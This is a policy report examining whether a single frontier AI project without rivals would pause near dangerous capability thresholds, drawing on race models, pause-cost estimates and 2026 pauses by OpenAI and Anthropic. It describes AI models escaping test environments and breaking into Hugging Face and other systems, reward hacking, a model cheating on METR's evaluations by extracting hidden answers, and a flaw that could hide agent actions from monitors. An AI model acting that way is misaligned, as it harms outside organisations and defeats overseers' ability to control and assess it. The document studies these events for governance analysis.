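# Would a single frontier AI project without rivals pause near dangerous thresholds?

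## The claim that a project without rivals could stop in time

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, which can write software, answer questions in most subjects and work through long tasks on a computer. A handful of companies, mostly American, build them. The most important step in building one is the training run. The developer feeds vast amounts of data to a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and specialised chips adjust the weights for weeks or months until the program performs well. The developer then tests and refines the program and sells access to it.

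Frontier training runs require large amounts of hardware and electricity. Researchers writing in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* estimate that training a model well beyond OpenAI's current flagship, Astra, would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the hardware and electricity for a leading run at about $480 million in 2025 and projects $6.6 billion for 2028, though it repeats a warning that the method behind such figures has serious limits. Proposals to restrict training usually set the limit by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a run uses.

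Some AI companies have long said they worry about competing with each other. OpenAI's Charter, as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), warns that late-stage development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". AGI is an AI system able to do essentially all economically useful human tasks (OpenAI's own definition requires only most of them). In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the developer Anthropic, called for slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that other heads of American AI firms backed him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools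 for a slowdown. But each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down.

One of the main reasons serious advocates give for a single frontier AI project is that, without rivals, it could pause. A pause here means a deliberate, reversible halt to a stated set of activities, with a condition for restarting. Such a project, called a consolidated project here, would hold a monopoly, in law or in practice, on frontier AI development. A joint project is a consolidated project that several governments run together. Nobody has built a consolidated project, and most governments are discussing milder measures. In September 2026, for example, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission jointly called for mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

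### Two monopolies and a competitor

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) sets out the strictest and oldest of the three designs that follow. It proposes a single, highly secure facility with the sole right to train models above a compute limit, suggested at 10²⁴ operations. A treaty would make any larger run elsewhere illegal. Signatory states would order cloud-computing firms to block such runs and would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that stayed out. Staff at the facility would monitor training throughout and abort a run at signs of dangerous capabilities. The consortium would start with systems no more capable than existing ones, try to make them provably safe, and move on to stronger ones only after succeeding. If it failed, it "would stop building and wait for new evidence and breakthroughs".

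Hausenloy and colleagues want exclusivity because of what they call a safety tax. Safer designs give up some capability and commercial appeal, so unsafe designs win under competition. *Taking control* (2023) makes the companion argument that a worldwide cap on compute would let MAGIC do its research "without getting locked into a dangerous race". Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the question of whether all this is politically feasible.

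The philosopher William MacAskill is more concerned with feasibility. His plan, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), was published by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI. It is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that set up the first global satellite communications network. The nine founding countries would be the members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that the semiconductor supply chain depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries, including China, could join later, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan off the founding list to make China more likely to do so. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. Members would stop training frontier models for AI research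 outside the project, and the draft treaty requires the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, a limit a thousand times higher than the one in the MAGIC paper. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build the AI.

MacAskill's design for an international project is unusually concrete for a proposal of its size, so it is the natural reference project for testing the claim about pausing. Among the things he wants from such a project, he ranks only political feasibility above "at least a short-term monopoly on the development of AGI". The first use he names for the monopoly is room to slow down during an intelligence explosion, the period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. He thinks that being able to pause even "for a few months at a time" could be hugely valuable. To gain a decisive lead, the project would fund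 training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. This would make AGI arrive sooner, which he says he would gladly accept in exchange for developers who can stop and start. MacAskill calls the plan tentative and the note work in progress.

The Blueprint that Abecassis and colleagues published in November 2025 makes a different kind of proposal. Its 29 authors, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, want "AI bridge powers" to pool chips, people and data so that they don't depend on the United States or China. Bridge powers are countries with research talent and some computing capacity, but too little to stay at the frontier alone. By the authors' figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

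The Blueprint makes no claim about pausing. It argues for speed, saying that a window is closing, that nations will probably need to act rapidly, and that the partnership's governance should allow quick decisions. The closest it comes to the subject is to remark that a public partnership need not chase short-term profit, and to hope that the partnership's responsible conduct might spread as developers compete for scarce researchers. The partnership would also compete with American and Chinese developers, so the Blueprint doesn't support the claim that a single project without rivals could stop.

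### The argument, premise by premise

Neither MacAskill nor Hausenloy and colleagues set the argument out in steps. It needs five premises.

1. Rivalry is what makes stopping costly. A developer that halts alone loses ground to whoever carries on.
2. Consolidation removes that rivalry.
3. Danger will be visible in time, meaning while a halt can still prevent the harm.
4. The people in charge will judge that stopping is worth its cost, including the medical and economic benefits that arrive later because of it.
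5. They can take that decision under the project's rules, and hold to it until the condition for restarting is met.

If rivalry is the only thing that makes stopping a disadvantage, and consolidation removes it entirely, then a consolidated project can pause without being overtaken. Whether it would choose to pause still depends on what its leaders see, what they care about and how they reach decisions, and the absence of a competitor settles none of these. Similarly, a company with a monopoly on a product can withdraw a faulty batch without losing customers to a competitor, but many monopolists would still prefer not to.

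MacAskill mostly writes about a project's ability to pause, including breathing space and the option to stop and start. His draft treaty contains no duty to pause and leaves the matter to a responsible scaling policy, a rulebook tying dangerous capabilities to safeguards, which the members would agree on later. Hausenloy and colleagues say their consortium *would* stop because its mandate would require it to, but they do not explain why officials would honour the mandate under pressure. A companion note summarised in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes a pause that does not need a consolidated project. The United States would halt frontier development for one month once AI crosses defined capability thresholds, and use the month to convene other nations and draft treaties.

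### A lone team in the standard race model

The best-known formal support for the claim is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

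A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. All teams then choose the same safety level. Let one of them shave a small amount ε off it. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of watching a rival win is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. On the other side, it would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Gain and loss balance at

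*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if that expression exceeds 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*.

With μ = 0.5 and maximal enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75%. Five teams choose 0.1, and the risk is 90%. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the risk to 50%. When every team can see every other team's capability, the risk also rises with the number of teams, from 83% for two to 92% for five with the same inputs. If each team knows only its own capability, the pattern is less regular. At high values of μ, extra teams can even reduce the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to change the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge.

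Their formulas assume at least two teams, and putting *n* = 1 into them gives a wrong answer, because a team can improve its odds of winning only against a rival. The result for a lone team follows directly from the payoffs. It wins whatever it does, so it gains nothing by cutting corners. Its expected payoff equals its safety level, *s*, and is highest at *s* = 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the average payoff under open information as the sum of two terms, one for winning and one for seeing a rival win. With one team the second term vanishes, leaving only the expected level of safety.

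In the example, going from five teams to two lowers the risk from 90% to 75%, while going from two to one eliminates it, whatever the values of μ and *e*. With open information, a leader far enough ahead also behaves as if it were alone, because its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. This is the formal counterpart of MacAskill's wish for a project decisively ahead of its competitors.

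The model reaches its reassuring result partly because of what it leaves out. It ignores time, so a successful AI is worth 1 whether it arrives next year or in a century. The only downside of precautions is that they reduce a team's chance of winning the race, so a team without rivals takes every precaution. The model also assumes that the team knows exactly how much risk it is running and decides as a single mind. It therefore supports the premises about rivalry and consolidation, but it assumes rather than supports the premises that danger is visible, that waiting is worthwhile and that the decision will hold.

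### Putting a price on delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, has built a race model in which delay does cost something. Each of several labs chooses what share of its computing power goes into making models more capable. Faster research brings the payoff forward and improves the lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the hazard of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab's stake. Slower research gives safety knowledge time to build up. Gan asks how much hazard a further month of delay must remove before a lab accepts it, and his answer for *N* racing labs is

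*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. With three labs and his chosen inputs the threshold is 8.3% a month. For labs under a common rule it is just *r*, or 0.25%. Putting *N* = 1 into the formula also leaves only *r*, so a lab with no competitors applies the same low threshold as a perfectly coordinated industry.

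In Gan's model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats the best human scientists in every field, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the same progress takes 69 months and the probability falls to 6%. These figures illustrate how competition multiplies the private reward for speed. They are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then fitted the strength of competition so that racing labs would match them.

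Even so, this supports the claim better than the older model does, because the lone developer here slows down even though it loses something by waiting. But if labs learned nothing from safety research during the delay, the coordinated labs in Gan's model would not slow down at all, since they would only be exposed to danger for longer. Also, the only loss from delay in the model comes from the labs' own discounting. The model leaves out what customers, patients and the wider public would lose by waiting or in a catastrophe, and a government project would have to weigh both.

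Rivals do not always race. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady pace. If the hazard of running ahead of safety is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high, racing forever is not an equilibrium but mutual restraint is, because each firm would lose its own profits in a disaster. At intermediate levels of hazard, either can be an equilibrium. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built for a while before deploying it, as real developers do.

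*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern with three zones. When players must commit to always developing safely or always unsafely, mutual unsafe play is the only equilibrium if the maximum risk of disaster is below about 51%, and mutual safe play is the only equilibrium if it is above about 92%. Participants who lagged behind in the experiment chose unsafe development more often. This is evidence for the premise about rivalry, though it comes from an idealised game and not from people running laboratories.

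The premise that rivalry discourages stopping holds up reasonably well, but its advocates seldom add that the effect is strongest when the danger is moderate or when rivals cannot see each other's progress. If everyone involved expected disaster with near certainty, competitors might well stop without merging, and a single project would then help less.

### Rivalry inside the project

Consolidating AI development into one project would not necessarily end rivalry. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine what would change if all Western AGI development went into one project while China continued separately. They accept that a single project would mean less racing between Western developers, but how much less is uncertain, because teams within the project could still race each other and government regulation might have tempered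 the race between separate companies anyway.

The reference project may hire more than one company, and those companies could race each other. If two contractors expect the next, larger training run to go to whichever shows the strongest model first, their situation is close to the two-team race of Armstrong and colleagues, except that the project's board decides who gets the run. Unlike a market, the board can announce that speed will not decide the award. Whether it would do so, and whether the contractors would believe it, depends on the board.

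Hadshar and Davidson's other doubt is political. A bigger lead over China gives the United States more time to pause. But if the projects merged partly to reach AGI before China, slowing down at the crucial moment might become politically harder, even with the bigger lead, because winning was part of the case for merging. Officials who won their budgets by promising to stay ahead would have to explain why they had stopped, and if they said the lead was big enough to allow a pause, critics would use that to question the continued funding.

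It is uncertain how much this applies to the reference project. MacAskill says the project's aim is to develop advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity, and he invites China to join. But he argues to Washington that the plan lets the United States entrench its dominance in AI, and the huge training runs are meant to put the project beyond rivals' reach. American politicians would probably promote it at home in those terms.

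Hadshar and Davidson also point out that a project without rivals would face less scrutiny. Competitors examine each other's systems, and they publish safety research partly to look more responsible than the next company. With one project, fewer outsiders have both the technical skill and the motive to expose malpractice. A merger that makes stopping easier could therefore also make it harder for anyone to learn that stopping is necessary. Overall, they find the effect of centralising very unclear. Their best guess is that it is probably net bad, mainly because it would concentrate power, and they doubt that it would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover, partly because they expect China to speed up in response. That last reason doesn't apply if no outside rival is close, which leaves their arguments about racing between teams, the founding story and the loss of outside critics.

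## What a pause consists of and what it costs to hold

Developers and their critics use the word "pause" for very different things. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI stopped one stage of training for two weeks while its customers went on using its products. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that thinks building superintelligence soon would probably end in human extinction, wants a much broader halt. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), describes a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has "justified confidence" that work can resume without catastrophic risk. MIRI thinks this could take decades. Both fit the definition of a pause, but they differ greatly in what developers give up and how much progress continues.

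### What a developer can halt

Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict what comes next in its data. A developer that halts pretraining gets no new base model, which every later stage builds on. Little work is lost, since developers save copies of the weights as they go and can resume from the latest one. They can also continue safety research, sell older models and build data centres. When OpenAI announced that it was pacing its model development, it also announced that it had joined a project in southern Ohio to build about eight gigawatts of AI infrastructure. Such purchases can make up for some of the delay. If a project doubles its stock of chips every year and delays a training run by six months, it can then make the run about 40% larger without making it longer. Existing base models can also keep improving, because the later stages of training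 add a good deal of ability.

The main later stage is reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model tasks inside software settings called environments, scores its attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In many of these tasks the model runs programs or uses other tools, so it can do real damage before its release. This is largely why the companies' 2026 pauses focused on reinforcement learning. Halting it keeps the model from learning new skills, but the developer can still pretrain the next model and write better tasks for when training resumes.

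Developers also use their unreleased models, mostly to write code and run experiments. Halting this internal use slows research, and would probably be the most important halt in the intelligence explosion that worries MacAskill. However, staff can go back to an older model, and if it is nearly as good, research hardly slows. The newer model's weights also stay on the developer's computers, where a thief could still steal them.

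A halt to public release does much less. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo. Withholding a model keeps it from criminals and costs the developer sales, but the company's staff can still use it, including to build its successor. If the danger is that a model acts against its developer's wishes, withholding it from customers leaves most of that danger in place.

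Research on better algorithms is the hardest activity to stop, because much of it needs only people and a modest number of chips. It also weakens any halt that relies on limiting the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, another MIRI proposal, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, gives the clearest treatment of the problem. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Under the proposal, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities.

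Scher and colleagues point out that training two existing models with freely available weights, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took only about four and five times as many operations as the proposed limit allows. They add that a run of a given size yields a more capable model every year, as algorithms and data improve. Suppose better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After two years, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ today, more than either of those models took. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, and they cite governments' experience with nuclear and chemical weapons research.

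A consolidated project could apply such restrictions more easily than a treaty body, because it would employ most of the relevant researchers and could give them other work. It would still have to decide which work counts as safety. OpenAI's safety plans, for example, include better methods of scoring a model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, so that training stops rewarding unsafe shortcuts. More accurate scoring would probably also make the model better at its tasks. So a project that halted everything except safety research would still make some progress on capabilities, and nobody has a good measure of how much.

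### What an idle gigawatt costs

The price of a pause depends on how the developer uses its chips in the meantime, and it is highest if a site stands idle. One example is a site drawing one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, a gigawatt supports about 700,000 chips, which cost $21.9 billion in total. OpenAI expects its eight-gigawatt Ohio project to support 2,500 long-term operating jobs, or a little over 300 per gigawatt.

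The other inputs are round-number assumptions. The chips stay useful for five years, each job costs $150,000 a year, and a contract requires the project to pay $60 per megawatt-hour for its electricity, whether used or not.

| Cost of an idle one-gigawatt site | Per year | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, $21.9 billion spread over five years | $4,375 million | $11.99 million |
| Electricity under contract, 8.76 million megawatt-hours | $526 million | $1.44 million |
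| Operating staff | $47 million | $0.13 million |
| Total | $4,948 million | $13.56 million |

An idle gigawatt therefore costs about $13.6 million a day, or just under $5 billion a year. Two weeks cost $190 million and three months cost $1.2 billion. An idle year costs about three-quarters as much as the leading training run that Abecassis and colleagues projected for 2028. These figures leave out buildings, interest and researchers' salaries, though researchers can do other work during a pause.

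Chips make up 88% of the bill, so the assumption about their service life matters most. If they become obsolete after three years, the site costs $21.5 million a day. Ending the pause early would not recover the money already spent on the chips. The daily charge for them represents the value they lose during the pause as newer chips surpass them. A consolidated project might slow that loss a little, because it would be the main customer for newer chips and could delay buying them.

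Lost revenue is harder to estimate. Suppose the project could have rented out its chips at $2 an hour each for 70% of the time. The site would have earned $23.5 million a day, or $8.6 billion a year. Adding all of that to the daily bill would count the fixed costs twice, because customers' payments would have covered them. The idle site gives up a total of $23.5 million a day, of which $13.6 million would have paid its fixed costs and about $9.9 million would have been profit.

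Moving the chips to other work removes much of this cost. Suppose the project stops training, gives half of its chips (350,000) to safety research and uses the rest to serve older models to customers. At the same price and usage, serving customers earns $11.8 million a day, which leaves $1.8 million of the daily bill uncovered. The large new supply might push prices down, and if it halved them, the uncovered part would rise to $7.7 million, still only a little more than half the cost of an idle site.

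Safety researchers may not be able to use 350,000 chips well at short notice, in which case some would still stand idle. Reallocating the chips also doesn't help the customers and patients who would have benefited from the next model. MIRI's agenda lists slower benefits among the disadvantages of a halt, and Scher and colleagues concede that the halt they propose would forgo useful AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Those losses do not appear in a project's accounts, and whether they are worth bearing depends mainly on how quickly waiting reduces the danger.

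Safeguards can keep costing money after a pause ends. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new system for monitoring its models as they work uses about 20% as much computing power as the work itself, though the figure varies widely between tasks. If a gigawatt site ran only monitored work, one chip in six would be doing the monitoring, at a cost of $2.3 million a day. Over twelve weeks, that would cost as much as leaving the whole site idle for two weeks.

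### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic made its first stops of the year before any public incident, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February, while training a model called Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning, it noticed reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly. The model kept addressing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned, and it added many disclaimers to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a saved copy of the weights and changed the training environments.

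By spring Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide its real thinking. In April it froze all changes to its environments for roughly a month. During the freeze it flagged faults in more than 10% of the environments in use. Its engineers had to fix each faulty environment and get it through a new review before using it in another training run.

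In the same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. These are the most definite restart conditions in any of the year's pauses, but they applied to environments and teams. Anthropic does not describe the April freeze as a halt to training.

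In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), OpenAI reported that it first gave a model trained for long-running tasks to a few staff. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed, so the company paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

A far more serious event in the same month led to the best-known pause. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, and of four other services. Fortune (2026) says OpenAI did not name those four. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published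 on 18 August, the company soon restored a restricted way of running code, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, while its engineers strengthened the research environments and extended monitoring to more of the work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. Smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company shifted resources towards safety in the meantime. OpenAI says the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figures.

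The second reason for the August slowdown, after the Hugging Face incident, was test results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards or stop. The highest for cybersecurity is called Critical, and a model reaches it if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level, and that it would therefore slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, so in this case a rule written in advance slowed a developer because of test results alone.

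The rule did not stop Astra for long. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold, judged its new safeguards sufficient and announced that it would release Astra soon, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities. It had restarted its largest run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. In mid-August, OpenAI had said that restarting would require more evidence that its models behave as intended. It published no figure or test result that would count as enough, and it decided for itself when the evidence was sufficient.

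Anthropic's summer pauses followed incidents involving its own models. On 30 July it disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times, after an outside tester mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during the institute's tests. Anthropic stopped outside organisations from testing the hacking abilities of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

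By 31 August both kinds of test had resumed. Outside testers now had to keep models in sealed environments, state in every prompt what was out of bounds, and monitor each run as it happened. Most reinforcement learning had resumed too. Some high-risk environments were waiting for human review, and others for an improved version of the software that blocks escape attempts.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), published on 19 August, reports Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic reported that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning in the past month. The two statements are compatible, since Anthropic's pause was narrower than OpenAI's, but they show how hard it is for outsiders to tell from a company's announcements what it has stopped.

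OpenAI's September pause was broader, covering reinforcement learning on the company's frontier models and their internal use. OpenAI announced it on 25 September, hours after disclosing that some of its agents had behaved in unexpected ways while searching US government websites. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) quotes the company as saying that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also said it expected to have to pause again. A later Reuters report, carried in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), says the pause was triggered by a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet.

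The pause ended on 1 October, but OpenAI did not give its account of the restart until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the pause lasted 11 days, so it began about five days before the announcement. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training. It said the agents had found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden their activity from its monitors.

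Deliberately looking for ways out is a better basis for restarting than a general statement of confidence, because the search could have shown that the defences were still too weak, and at first it did. But the company ran the exercise itself. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, reported other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the repairs.

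### Stopping while rivals kept going

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted work on their most advanced models while competing with each other and with other companies, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that competitors cannot stop. But the halts were short. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and an 11-day stop uses up only about a sixteenth of that lead. American competitors are closer to each other than that, but OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their work in overlapping weeks, so each lost less ground to the other than it would have by stopping alone. These halts don't show what either company would do if it needed a six-month pause.

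Companies already manage stops of a few weeks, so a single project would be justified on this ground only if it made longer ones possible. No company halted its frontier training in 2026 for close to the few months that MacAskill has in mind. OpenAI's two halts to reinforcement learning on its newest models lasted 25 days in total.

The triggers are less encouraging for a single project. Most of the summer's halts came after a model had already done something harmful or forbidden. The exceptions are Anthropic's stops in February and April and OpenAI's slowdown on Astra, when the companies acted on what they found in training or testing. Anthropic later wrote in an analysis of its own incidents that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A project that relied on similar checks might have seen no reason to stop in July 2026, even if it was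 free to.

Outside pressure contributed to these halts too. Hugging Face and the government agencies were independent organisations with their own reasons to object, and lawmakers were pressing the AI companies to slow down. If a single project's agents broke into a member government's systems, that government would have the same reasons to object but, as a part-owner, it would also have an interest in keeping the matter quiet.

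## Why evidence of danger may stay unclear until late

A project that is free to stop still depends on warning signs to know when it should. A warning sign is any finding or argument that should raise a decision-maker's estimate of how likely an AI system is to do grave harm. Test scores, incidents and theoretical arguments can all be warning signs, but they differ in how early they come and how easily people can explain them away.

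Test scores come from tasks that evaluators set for a model, such as attacking a practice computer. Evaluators can run these tests before release and repeat them, but each task only approximates the real danger, and somebody has to judge how closely. Incidents are cases where a model actually does something harmful or forbidden, like the break-in at Hugging Face. They are harder to dismiss, but they come after at least some of the harm, and people can still disagree about whether the model's tendencies or a badly configured test was to blame.

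Theoretical arguments that AI will be dangerous because of how developers build and train it can be made years ahead, but they seldom single out a particular system, and informed people weigh them very differently. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI as believing that the arrival of superintelligence means almost certain doom. His own calculations cover starting risks from 1% to 99%.

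### Ability is easier to prove than its absence

A single success on a test is nearly proof that a model has the ability being tested, such as breaking into a well-protected browser. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too few attempts.

Suppose a model succeeds at some attack once in a hundred attempts. Evaluators who try it a hundred times will see only failures 37% of the time, while a criminal who steals the model and runs it 500 times has a 99% chance of at least one success. After *n* failures in a row, evaluators can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Long tasks are expensive to run, so *n* is often small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that each model compared got eight attempts at designing biological sequences.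 On a pass-or-fail task, eight straight failures would still be compatible with a success rate of about 30%.

Test results also depend on the testers' skill. Anthropic writes that getting the best scientific work out of a model takes scientific expertise, experience with AI and often several rounds of trial and error. A weak result may therefore reflect the testers' limits, though skilled testers may also get results that an ordinary user could not.

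Hacking is one of the easier abilities to test, because anyone with the target software can check whether an attack works. Even so, OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its suspicion that Astra had reached the Critical level. Its first announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), was based on expert judgement and a few days of internal tests. Eleven days later, OpenAI still referred to "preliminary evidence".

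When OpenAI confirmed the level, it described what had changed. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on known software flaws, but the company worried that some of the answers had been in the model's training data. So it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that developers had disclosed between June and August in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that took control of the host computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control.

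Those working attacks were much better evidence than the perfect score, which could have come partly from memory. A perfect score also puts no upper limit on ability, because the test has no harder tasks left. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tries to measure how long a task Astra can do without first writing out its reasoning. This matters for safety because many monitoring systems read that reasoning. Astra scored near the top of the test, so the evaluators could give only a wide range, from 8 minutes to an hour. They had earlier predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. If Astra's true figure is at least 8 minutes, the ability arrived more than a year early, and by then the test could no longer measure it precisely.

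### Eleven hours or 270

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half of the time. METR uses this figure to judge how close a model is to doing AI research by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it put code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The time horizon estimate depends on how METR treats these attempts.

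| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None published |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. The middle estimate's interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

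Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the work honestly, but a model that cheated might have been able to do the work without cheating. Counting it as success makes sense if the worry is a model that achieves its goals by any means, since finding a way around the rules is a dangerous skill. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

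METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible fallback, but the trend is least reliable for a model far ahead of its predecessors, which is the case that would most justify a pause.

Anthropic also relies on trends. One reason it gave for judging Mythos 5 to be below its threshold for automated research was that it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI. Nobody can tell that a doubling is sustained until it has lasted for some time, and by then a project would have less time to react than it had planned for.

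### Two unclear answers in biology

Researchers have long worried that AI could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on harmless tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and the best AI models then available, with safety filters off, while the other half had only the internet.

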